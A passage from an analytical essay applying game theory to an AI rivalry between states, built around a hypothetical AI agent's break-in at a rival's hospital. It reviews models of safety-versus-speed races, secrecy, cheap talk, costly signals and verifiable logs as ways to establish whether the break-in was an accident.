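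The pact could make sending technical detail better for A than sending a bare warning. If B's restraint were worth r to A, A would gain r − 0.6 by sending the detail in return, which is more than the 1 it gains from a bare warning if r is above 1.6. But B would have to give up the most valuable technology in the race, and A would have to hand over capability information for years. Stafford and Trager show that a pact can sometimes survive even when one side cannot observe whether the other is complying, but they concede that a major power would be less willing to take that risk than a small state under an ally's nuclear protection. A bare warning, by contrast, is worth sending even if A gets nothing back and the two states never deal with each other again.

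Such a pact could even discourage warnings. In the version of the model where the laggard can do research secretly, an accident reveals that research, and the leader stops sharing. A laggard that had broken its promise would therefore have a strong reason to hide the accident, even though the accident might also endanger the leader.

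## Why states keep capability information secret

A sends a warning when Δ·h > g, where g is the amount A loses when a message reveals something about its AI systems. The examples so far assumed a value for g. A rival can exploit capability information in several ways, but having it can also leave the rival worse off, for example in a race where each side can go faster by taking more risk.

### A race in which safety costs speed

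Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model such a race in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states compete to build a powerful but dangerous technology, such as a biological weapon or an advanced AI system. The race has four steps:

1. Chance gives each state a research capability x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each state chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort away from the race, so the state's performance is k = x − s.
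3. One state wins, and a state with higher performance has a better chance.
4. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

A state that wins without a disaster gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is the enmity between the two states. If there is a disaster, both get 0. At η = 0.9, the loser gets 0.1, so a rival's success is nearly as bad for it as a disaster.

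The probability that state i beats state j is

exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)].

The number m is the race's *decisiveness*, or how reliably a small lead wins. At m = 0, luck alone decides the winner. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 88 percent at m = 20.

The model has three versions. Under *unknown* information, neither state knows even its own capability. Under *private* information, each state knows only its own, and under *public* information, each knows both. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the private case closer to real races, which governments often conduct in secret. The unknown case is also plausible, since a state can know how much money and talent it has without knowing whether they are enough to build the technology.

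### What happens when rivals learn each other's strength

The results are easiest to work out when m is so large that the state with the higher performance always wins. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is then min(1, Δ/η), where Δ is now the gap in capability rather than a reduction in the chance of an accident. With η at 0.9, a gap of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.11, so the chance of disaster is 89 percent. A gap of 0.9 gives a safety level of 1 and no risk.

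Suppose the gap is 0.1 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. The laggard could then win with any safety level below 0.1. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.1 to it, and losing only 0.02, so it would overtake. If the leader chooses 0.11 instead, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to about 0.01, which is worth no more to it than losing. The leader can therefore use its advantage to be safer only up to the point where the laggard would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

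If each state knows only its own capability, its safety level in this limit is x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. Stronger states are safer because they expect to win anyway. Two pairs of states illustrate how much safety levels change when states learn each other's capabilities.

| Capabilities | Gap | Leader's safety, private information | Leader's safety, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
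| 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 1 |

The leader in the first pair learns that a rival is right behind it and gives up most of its safety, while the leader in the second learns that it has no serious competitor.

In each pair, both states prefer the same choice between secrecy and disclosure. The leader wins either way, so its payoff equals its safety level, and the laggard gets a tenth of that. In the close race, secrecy gives the leader a payoff of 0.63 instead of 0.11 and the laggard 0.06 instead of 0.01. In the lopsided race, both would do better if capabilities were public. But the states can't tell which kind of race they are in without exchanging capability information, which would leave both worse off if the race is close.

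Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the close race with the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite. Each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the United States underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, he made speed a priority, and the United States launched its own satellite in January 1958 after a failed attempt in December. The revelation of Soviet progress sped up the race, though the space race was less dangerous than most of those the model is about.

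### How decisive the race has to be

Whether openness is dangerous on average depends on m. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plot of the risk of disaster for μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and riskier when m is above it.

The reason is clearest for two states that know they are equally capable. Given the payoffs, each chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, this is 0.11 at m = 20 and 0.37 at m = 6, and both states choose full safety once m is below about 2.2. As m falls, luck matters more and a state gains less by cutting corners, so evenly matched rivals quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because each expects a gap between its capability and its rival's.

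It is never riskier for states to be ignorant of even their own capability than for each to know its own privately. A weak state that knows it is weak may take risks with safety to have any chance of winning. If it doesn't know, it assumes it has an even chance and has less reason to take those risks.

The model generalises an earlier one from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which the team with the best performance always wins. The formulas in that paper give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

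| Enmity | μ | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. Under private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls with the square of μ. Under public information, the two teams only have to be close in skill for the winner to be dangerous, and the chance of that falls more slowly. Public information is therefore worst relative to private information when skill matters a lot.

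The third row uses the same values as the figure with the crossover at 6, and openness adds no risk there once the better performer is certain to win. In that example, openness is therefore harmful only in races that are decisive but still depend partly on luck. The phrase "the curse of too much information", from Armstrong and colleagues, overstates the case against openness. They recommend more sharing when skill matters little and enmity is low, and more secrecy when skill matters a lot or enmity is high. They also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that rivals need to reach agreements.

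Nobody can measure m directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues use scientists' confidence about a technology as a proxy. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States was certain enough to forecast when it would have a bomb and was spending heavily to build one. The conditions of a race can therefore favor openness at first and secrecy later. AI development would resemble the later stage if it mostly scaled up known methods, and the earlier stage if it depended on an undiscovered idea.

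In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But an AI agent can hack a hospital long before any state has won, so Emery-Xu and colleagues add a version in which the loser's safety also counts. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it chooses to be less cautious. When capabilities are unknown and η is 0.9, a state that was already taking some risk reduces its safety level by 45 percent if both sides' safety counts equally.

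Rivals could also make openness less dangerous by reducing what the loser stands to lose. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) model a pledge by AI firms to donate much of any enormous profit, and find that it works like a reduction in enmity. If the pledge cut enmity from 0.9 to 0.45, a leader with a known advantage of 0.1 would choose a safety level of 0.22 instead of 0.11. States would need a comparable way to share the gains, and a way to convince each other that the winner would honour it.

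### Secrecy as a bargaining advantage

In the race model, secrecy either helps both sides or hurts both, but when they are dividing something between them, a secret can help one at the other's expense.

Fearon explained why states hide strength they already have. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that start with no private information. Each invests in military capacity, and then they bargain, with war as the alternative. In a large class of such models, states have an incentive to create uncertainty about how much capacity they have, even though this risks war.

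Fearon's $100 example shows what a state can gain by hiding its strength. Suppose A and B are disputing $100, and war would cost each of them $20. A is either weak, with an even chance of winning, or strong, with a 70 percent chance, so war is worth $30 to a weak A and $50 to a strong one. If B knew that A was weak, it could offer $30 and keep $70. If B thinks both types are equally likely, offering $30 would leave it with $70 if A was weak but only $10 from a war with a strong A, or $40 on average. B does better to offer $50, which either type would accept, and keep the other $50. A weak A therefore gets $20 more than it would if B knew it was weak.

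A strong A has no reason to prove its strength in this example, because B would still offer only $50. But if B thinks A has only a 25 percent chance of being strong, it offers $30, since that gamble is now worth $55 to it. If A turns out to be strong, they fight a war that openness would have prevented. The war wastes $40, all of which B loses, and A gains nothing from the secret.

States often choose this kind of secrecy. Lindsey (2015) points out in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly and with little sacrifice.

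### Inspections that expose other secrets

A state may be willing to prove one fact but unable to do so without exposing others. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch a state that breaks an arms-control agreement, but not so much that the other side would gain more by using the information to attack or build more arms than by keeping the agreement. If any monitoring that could catch cheating would also reveal too much, no agreement is possible.

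In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, some level of inspection would always support an agreement, even if that state could arm very quickly. Agreement is difficult because inspections can also expose other secrets kept in the same place.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed inspections mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted full inspections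 and avoided the war if inspections had not also threatened Saddam's security. Iraq's plan to resume its programmes makes that claim less certain, but the case does show that secrecy can protect a regime from one danger while exposing it to another.

States also hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The Admiralty thought the shortage acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know about it. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, because spies and newspapers could easily follow a battleship's construction without inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit this way, because they are not large objects that observers can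 easily tell apart from civilian technology.

Inspectors can also learn things worth copying. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. It later decided it could not accept its own proposal, because the inspections would have exposed its stealth technology and industrial processes to Soviet spying. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles made there.

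A faces the same problem if it lets B's investigators read the agent's full logs after the hospital break-in. The investigators could confirm that nobody ordered the attack, but they could also learn how A builds its agents and where its own networks are weak. Withholding those details protects only A, but B doesn't need them to decide whether the break-in was deliberate.

### Hiding a programme until it is too late to attack

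A state whose power is about to grow has another reason to keep its progress secret. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that can try to build nuclear weapons and a rival that imperfectly observes its progress. Without an agreement, the rival waits until success seems imminent and then attacks, so it may fight a preventive war by mistake. An appendix shows that war does not occur once the weapons exist, because the rival would rather make a bigger concession than fight. The danger is greatest shortly before the programme succeeds, when the state building the weapons has most reason to make them look far from finished.

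Secrecy can help a state that is growing stronger and hurt its rival. In the earlier example of a commitment problem, B knew that A's chance of winning a war was about to rise from 50 to 80 percent, so it fought immediately for an expected total of 4. Suppose instead that B doesn't know about the change and that the two states currently split the prize evenly. If nothing changes, peace is worth 5 to B. If A does become stronger, B gets 0.5 this year and 0.1 a year afterwards, or 1.4 in total. B prefers to wait if it thinks the probability of the change is below about 28 percent. If A is about to become stronger but keeps B's estimate below that level, A avoids a war, and B ends up with 1.4 instead of the expected 4 from fighting.

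States do not always benefit from looking weak. In a separate theory of deals to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that agreements are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the programme is close to success. A late deal has to offer the state more. A state that wants concessions in return for stopping may therefore exaggerate its progress, while one that intends to finish will hide it.

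### When secrecy makes a rival overreact

The missile gap of the late 1950s is the best-known example of secrecy backfiring. The Soviet Union was hiding weakness, while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Schelling defended Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal as a way to reassure a nervous enemy, but Moscow did not welcome it because, according to War on the Rocks, Soviet security depended on "keeping the Americans in the dark about its relative weakness".

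According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up rapidly in response. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure of the true Soviet number might have prevented a dangerous race.

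Their own figures make that less certain. The United States went on to produce more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had learned the truth, though earlier orders may account for some of it. They also give no evidence that the rush made an accident more likely, which is the risk in their model. The episode is clearer evidence that secrecy and bluffing hurt the Soviet Union, which ended up facing a much larger American force.

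The Manhattan Project is closer to the model. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the government to delay development for more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that uncertainty about Germany's progress was part of why the project put speed before safety. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But fear of a German bomb can't explain all the risks the project took. Teller and others were still worried when the first test went ahead in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

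Openness can also avert preventive wars, according to a theory that Monteiro developed with Alexandre Debs and summarises in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* If a rival can see perfectly whether a state is investing in a large and rapid increase in its power, the state expects that investing would provoke an attack, so it doesn't invest and peace prevails. This is consistent with Bas and Coe's theory if the effect of openness depends on timing. Openness before a programme starts can deter it, but discovery when it is nearly complete may bring an attack. Coe and Vaynman add that a state will accept such openness only if its rival can't turn what it learns into a military advantage.

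### Which omissions B can accept

B doesn't necessarily lose anything when A leaves its capabilities out of the warning about the hospital. If the two are close rivals in a decisive race, B benefits, because clear evidence that they were nearly level could lead both to cut back on safety. But if A is so far ahead that B would stop racing if it knew, the omission puts both in more danger, and A would do better to reveal its lead separately.

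B has a real grievance if A is using secrecy to get better terms in a dispute or to hide that it is about to overtake B. But demanding capability information during an incident would not help B decide about the hospital, since weak and strong states can both have accidents.

B may suspect the worst about whatever A leaves out. A can't remove that suspicion by explaining why it keeps secrets, since a state about to overtake B would also claim to be protecting its networks or preventing a more dangerous race.

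## When a rival believes an unproven claim of accident

A wants B to believe the break-in at the hospital was an accident whether or not A ordered it, because retaliation lowers A's payoff by 8 either way. A therefore sends the same message in both cases, which gives B no reason to change its earlier estimate of a 60 percent chance that the break-in was an attack. B retaliates whether or not A is telling the truth.

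On its own, A's message is cheap talk. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes for a game theory course at MIT, points out that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. In some games this is the only equilibrium, such as when the receiver has only two possible responses and the sender wants the same one whatever the facts are. A is in that position, because B can only retaliate or hold back and A always wants it to hold back. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, similarly concludes that outsiders learn nothing from an AI company's statement of ethical commitment unless such statements reliably go together with ethical behaviour.

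A could get around this with evidence that B can check. Without it, B can believe A only if an attacker would have a reason not to make the same claim.

### What A can say when interests partly overlap

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard analysis of cheap talk. In its model, a sender knows a number that a receiver needs in order to choose an action, but the two disagree somewhat about which action is best. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the number falls in. In the standard example, more ranges are possible when the two sides' interests are closer.

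Suppose the number is the share of the hospital's network that A's agent has reached, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. B wants to shut down that share. A wants B to shut down 0.1 more, to be sure that the agent is gone. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share B shuts down and the share that side wants shut down. If B believed exact figures, A would add 0.1 to all of them. But A can credibly call the spread "limited" when the true share is below 0.3 and "widespread" when it is above. B then shuts down 0.15 or 0.65 of the network. At a true share of exactly 0.3, A's ideal is 0.4, which is equally far from both. A therefore prefers 0.15 when the true share is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to use the wrong word.

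If A wanted only 0.05 more than B did, it could use three grades instead of two. If A wanted at least 0.25 more, B could learn nothing from A.

Some parts of a warning are therefore more believable than others. After an accident, A and B want nearly the same clean-up, so B can take A's account of the spread fairly seriously. Their interests don't overlap in this way on the question of intent, so B has less reason to believe A's claim that it was an accident. B should still be careful about A's advice to switch off the booking server, since an attacker might have its own reasons for wanting that.

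### Why theorists disagree about talk between rivals

In Crawford and Sobel's model, only the sender has secrets and only the receiver acts, whereas rival states do both. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that when both sides have secrets and both act, talk alone can prevent an arms race, even though each state always wants the other to stay unarmed.

In their model, each of two states privately knows what new weapons would cost it. Most states would prefer that neither side armed, but every state would rather arm than go without the weapons while its rival has them. A few have such low costs that they arm whatever the other side does. States with slightly higher costs arm because they fear their rival is one of these few. That gives states with still higher costs a reason to arm, and the fear can spread until every state does.

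Suppose each state's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a state loses 2 if it is the only one unarmed and gains 0.0027 if it is the only one armed. Only about three states in 1,000 would arm regardless of what their rival did, but without talk all of them arm. If each state can announce "dove" or "hawk" before deciding, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give an equilibrium with the following behaviour.

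| Kind of state | Share of states | What it announces | When it arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | 4% | Dove | Always |
| Fairly tough | 6% | Hawk | Unless the rival also says "hawk" |
| Normal | 90% | Dove | Only if the rival says "hawk" |

Neither state arms in 81 percent of pairs. The very tough states lie and say they are doves, because they want to arm against an unprepared rival. The fairly tough states admit to being hawks because they care most about matching what the rival does, and the announcement ensures a match. If both states say they are hawks, neither arms, and if only one does, both arm. Since the fairly tough states identify themselves as hawks, a state that hears "dove" is probably dealing with a normal one and can trust it.

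A rival that believes an unproven claim will sometimes be wrong. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval agreement that limited Germany's fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. The British knew they could not easily judge Hitler's strength and took the chance, but Hitler was signing treaties he did not intend to keep.

The result depends on each state's costs being unrelated to its rival's and on very aggressive states being rare. Baliga and Sjöström also exclude faulty warning systems and large advantages from striking first, two situations in which talk would not help. The first exclusion matters for the hospital because B has detected an intruder and may be misreading it. Such talk might do more to stop the two states from building extra attack agents after the incident than to establish what happened.

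Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, are much more pessimistic. In their model, two states are both unsure whether military technology favours the attacker, and each gets a slightly inaccurate reading. A state with a high reading does best to cooperate if its rival cooperates, while one with a low reading does best to defect whatever its rival does.

Suppose a state cooperates only if it is at least 75 percent sure that its rival will, and the two states' readings differ by at most 1. Any state with a reading below −1 defects. To be 75 percent sure that its rival's reading is above −1, a state needs a reading of at least −0.5. But the rival also needs a reading of at least −0.5 to cooperate, and to be 75 percent sure that the rival has one, the state needs a reading of at least 0. Repeating this reasoning raises the minimum to 0.5, then to 1, and so on without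 end. No reading is high enough, so neither state ever cooperates, even if both are certain that cooperation would benefit them.

Letting the two states talk often changes nothing, because each wants the other to cooperate regardless of what it plans to do itself. If only one state can speak, no finite list of messages helps. If both can speak and each chooses between two messages, Acharya and Ramsay prove that talk fails when each state would need to be more than 87.5 percent sure of the other before cooperating. They couldn't show that every form of talk fails. Cooperation becomes possible without talk if states need much less confidence, such as 33 percent in one of their examples.

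The two models disagree mostly because they differ in what the states don't know. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state knows its own costs and can reveal something about them, while in Acharya and Ramsay's, neither state has a private fact that would settle the matter. A knows whether it ordered the break-in, so its claim is at least about something it could reveal. But if B fears that AI agents may have made surprise attacks profitable in general, A is as unsure about that as B is, and nothing A says about the hospital will remove the fear.

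Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish these problems in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*. Mistrust is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do, misperception is imperfect information about what it did, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about what it believes. Baliga and Sjöström's states face mistrust, and Acharya and Ramsay's face something closer to misunderstanding. The hospital case begins with misperception, but B's mistrust of A makes it dangerous.

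### When costless words have consequences

These models leave out a reason for honesty that arises when a state expects to deal with the same rival again. In *The Might of the Pen* (2002), the political scientist Anne Sartori argued that a state caught bluffing finds it harder to get others to believe it in later disputes. States therefore often tell the truth, and give way on lesser issues, so that others will believe them on the issues they care about most. Her result holds only if a state values being believed later more than what it could gain by bluffing now.

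Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, looks instead at how a threatened state can respond. In many models of crises, it can only give in or stand firm. Real states can also look for new allies, build arms, mobilise troops or strike first. A hostile statement can provoke any of these responses, so a state has a reason not to make one lightly, and its rival can learn from the statement even though making it requires no sacrifice. But a determined state may keep quiet to avoid provoking its rival, and the two can end up in a war that an honest statement would have prevented. In Trager's simulations, this kind of diplomacy still makes conflict less likely overall.

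Trager's model is about threats, but the same reasoning shows why the timing of an accident warning matters. Suppose an attack on the hospital is worth 5 to A if the agent finishes its work and nothing if B cuts it off early, and B has a 30 percent chance of tracing the agent without help. If A attacks deliberately and keeps quiet, it gains 5 and expects to lose 2.4 through retaliation, for a net gain of 2.6. If it warns B, B disconnects the server and the attack is worth nothing, so A keeps quiet. A state whose agent escaped by accident has no attack to protect and does better to warn B immediately, so B can believe an early warning.

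This stops working if B's chance of tracing the agent is above 62.5 percent, because an attacker then expects to lose more by staying silent than it gains from the attack. A state that claims an accident only after B has identified its agent may be trying to avoid punishment. A therefore has to send the message while it still seems possible that A could stay silent and escape identification.

People may also give unbacked words more weight than theory suggests. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), Tingley and Walter paid volunteers to play a laboratory game in which defenders tried to keep potential entrants out. Defenders who could send threats, with no penalty for bluffing, deterred opponents in the early rounds and were more eager to fight after threatening. This gives only modest support for a channel between rivals. A threat concerns something the speaker can still choose to do, and making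 one seems to have made the players more willing to do it, whereas calling an incident an accident cannot change what caused it. The volunteers were also individuals playing for money, while a government deciding whether to retaliate would have intelligence staff looking for reasons to doubt the message.

### How costly a lie must be

Suppose B holds back when A claims an accident, but goes on investigating. With probability d it discovers that A lied, and A then loses a total of L. This total includes the retaliation that A had put off and anything more that A loses for having lied. An attacker that lies expects to lose d·L, while one that admits the attack loses 8. It does at least as well by admitting the truth if

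d·L ≥ 8.

If L is 20, d must be at least 0.4, meaning B must expose at least 40 percent of lies. The required share is 80 percent if L is 10 and 20 percent if L is 40.

If B only carried out the postponed retaliation, L would be 8, the same loss an attacker would suffer by confessing. Attackers would then always try lying first unless B exposed every lie. B therefore has to treat an exposed liar more harshly than a state that confesses. At L = 20, the extra loss is 12. Lost credibility alone could account for this, because 12 equals the retaliation A would suffer after one and a half later accidents in which B refused to believe it.

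The outcome changes abruptly at d = 0.4. If d is slightly below 0.4, every attacker lies. B knows this, remains 60 percent sure of an attack and retaliates, so the honest sender gains nothing. If d is slightly above 0.4, attackers no longer gain by lying, and B gets the full benefit of a credible channel, 2.4 per incident. A small improvement in B's investigators could therefore be very valuable, but only if it raises d above 0.4.

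A smaller penalty may be enough if A considers it before attacking. Suppose again that an attack is worth 5 to A, this time even if A later has to explain it. If A attacks and B believes its lie, A gains 5 and expects to lose d·L. With L at 20, A expects to lose more than it gains once d is above 0.25. At d = 0.3, a state that had already attacked would still lie, but it would have done better not to attack. B could then believe claims of accident because there would be few attacks to lie about. However, a state that valued the attack at more than 6 would still attack and lie, so B needs to be confident that such states are rare.

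*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. A's claim is cheap talk if lying carries no penalty. If the penalty were so large that A might stay silent but would never lie, B could treat the claim almost as evidence. The penalty condition applies between these extremes and assumes that B never mistakes an honest claim for a lie.

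### Paying now or paying for a broken word

A can also make its claim more believable by sending a costly signal. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two kinds. Leaders *tie hands* by doing something that will hurt them only if they break a commitment, such as making a public promise that voters will remember. They *sink costs* by taking on a cost immediately that they can't recover whatever happens next. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

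Many real acts both sink costs and tie hands. Mobilising troops was Fearon's example of a sunk cost, but Slantchev (2004) points out that it also ties hands, because it improves a state's chance of winning if war comes. The penalty L is a form of tying hands, since A incurs it only if A lied.

Patell and Guest adapt these games to a rivalry over AI. In their model, State A is about to gain overwhelming power through AI and wants to convince State B that it won't use that power to threaten B's survival. A is either restrained or aggressive, and B doesn't know which. B can start a preventive war before A gets the power, or wait. Patell and Guest compare four ways A could back its promise with a sacrifice.

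| Mechanism | When A pays | Result in the basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Even an aggressive A keeps the promise if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | An aggressive A pays too, so B learns nothing |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | An aggressive A pays too, so B learns nothing |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps the promise | Same as tying hands |

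Sunk costs fail to show that a state is restrained because an aggressive state gains more from avoiding a preventive war, including the chance to dominate its rival later. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. Tying hands and reducible costs work by making the promise not worth breaking. If domination were worth 30 to an aggressive A, breaking the promise would have to lose it at least 30. B still wouldn't know which type it faced, but it wouldn't need to, because both types would make the promise and keep it.

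Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary damage to a state's reputation would be large enough. Voters may not punish a leader for deceiving a foreign enemy, and a state that dominates the world has less reason to care what others think of it. A's intentions could also change. If B would lose 10 from a preventive war and 50 from being dominated, it attacks despite the promise when it sees more than a 20 percent chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive. These results are for the hardest case, in which B is sure that A will gain overwhelming power. Patell and Guest expect reassurance to be easier if B is less sure.

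An accident claim differs from such a promise because it concerns the past. B can accept a promise that both types make if both will keep it. But once the agent is in the hospital, a statement that both types make gives B no reason to change its belief. However, A needs only an act that would lose an attacker more than the 8 it would gain from fooling B. The act doesn't have to outweigh the value of dominating the world.

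### What A can do after an incident

**Stopping the system.** Suppose A switches off every agent of the same kind for a month, which costs its companies 3. This is a sunk cost, but it is higher for an attacker, which also gives up whatever it still hoped to gain from the operation. If that gain is worth 5, an attacker loses 8 in total by shutting down. An honest state accepts a loss of 3 to avoid losing 8, but an attacker would lose as much as it avoided, so it has no reason to imitate an honest state.

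If the attacker already has most of what it wanted and expects to gain only 2 more, it would lose 5 from a one-month shutdown and would accept that to escape retaliation. It would lose 8 from a two-month shutdown, while an honest state would lose 6. If the attacker has nothing left to gain, an honest state can't set itself apart by accepting a longer shutdown unless it loses at least the 8 it would have lost to retaliation. A should therefore stop its agents early, before an attacker would have finished. B also has to be able to see that the agents have stopped, and an attacker with a different kind of agent in reserve could accept the shutdown and use those agents to continue the attack.

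Paying compensation to the hospital costs an accidental intruder and an attacker the same amount, so B can't tell from the payment which of them it is dealing with. The payment may still prevent retaliation by making restraint easier for B's leaders. If voters' anger would lower the leaders' payoff from holding back after an accident by 3, compensation that removed the anger would restore the full value of a credible warning.

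Compensation could reveal more if A paid it as a deposit. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its commitment. They mention AI chips kept in another jurisdiction, which their owner could still use remotely. In the hospital case, A could deposit 20 and recover it if an inquiry found no sign of an order. If the inquiry exposed 40 percent of lies and B gave up its own retaliation in return for the deposit, an attacker would expect to lose 8, the same as if it confessed. When a deposit backs a promise, it is hard for the holder to decide when to return it, because the promise's value depends on what A does for years. An inquiry into a single break-in has a clearer end, though an attacker could still hope to outlast it.

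**Admitting fault publicly.** A public statement commits A more than a private message does, because more people will know if it turns out to be a lie. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei in which public accountability made assurances more credible. A government that has apologised on television for a company's mistake would struggle to explain later that it had ordered the attack itself, so publicity should increase L. Publicity won't increase d unless it also brings forward witnesses or gives journalists a reason to investigate.

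Publicity also has drawbacks. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models rivals whose leaders change over time and who can send costly messages before deciding whether to fight. The messages make conflict less likely to start, and if they stay private, they have no effect on how long a conflict lasts. But if there is even a small chance that they leak, a failed attempt at reconciliation can become public, and conflicts last longer. An apology that B publicly rejects could similarly make it harder for either government to try again. B's voters would also learn from the apology whose agent had been in their hospital, possibly before B's leaders had decided to hold back. A could avoid some of this by warning B privately first and promising to admit fault publicly within a few days.

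## How a state can prove an accident without revealing capabilities

If A can show B evidence about the break-in, it relies less on penalties for lying, or on sacrifices such as shutting down its agents, to be believed. The company that ran the agent should have a log of who started it, what instructions it received and what it did. B will still wonder whether A faked the log and why A left parts of it out.

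### How good the evidence has to be

Suppose an honest A can always produce a log that points to an accident, and an attacker can forge an equally convincing one with probability φ. B's estimate of the probability of an attack, before it sees the log, is q. A convincing log then comes from an attacker in a share qφ of all incidents and from an honest state in a share 1 − q. With the payoffs of the hospital case, B retaliates only if an attack is more likely than an accident, so it holds back when

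qφ ≤ 1 − q.

If q = 0.6, then 0.6φ must not exceed 0.4, so B can accept evidence that an attacker could forge up to two-thirds of the time. The standard rises quickly as B becomes more suspicious.

| B's suspicion before the evidence (q) | Highest φ at which B holds back |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |

Evidence that only just meets the standard protects A but does not reduce B's expected loss. At q = 0.6, that loss is 2.4 + 3.6φ, compared with 4.8 if B sees no evidence and retaliates. Unforgeable evidence therefore reduces B's expected loss by 2.4, evidence forgeable one time in three reduces it by 1.2, and evidence forgeable two times in three does not reduce it at all. An honest A avoids its loss of 8 in all three cases. A has little reason to improve evidence that B already accepts, so B may have to pay for better evidence itself.

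An honest state may also fail to find its log. If it can produce one only half the time, the condition at q = 0.6 becomes 0.6φ ≤ 0.2, so φ can be at most 1/3. If B receives no log, it becomes more suspicious and retaliates, so a company that keeps poor records exposes its government to retaliation for a real accident.

Independent records help because an attacker has to forge them all. At q = 0.9, two records are just enough if an attacker has a one-in-three chance of forging each. The two might be the company's log and a foreign network operator's record of the same traffic. The calculation fails if forging one record makes it easier to forge the other.

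Evidence becomes weaker if A can choose which results to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one test but can then run more in private and disclose only some of the results. The sender cannot get the full benefit of its commitment if it could gain by selecting results and the receiver is unsure enough how many extra tests the sender can run. Suppose a forensic test clears an attacker by luck 20 percent of the time. At q = 0.6, one test easily meets the standard. But an attacker that runs five tests and shows only the best result has a 67.2 percent chance of clearing itself, which is slightly too high to meet it. B should therefore choose the test or insist on seeing every result.

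### Sealing the log in advance

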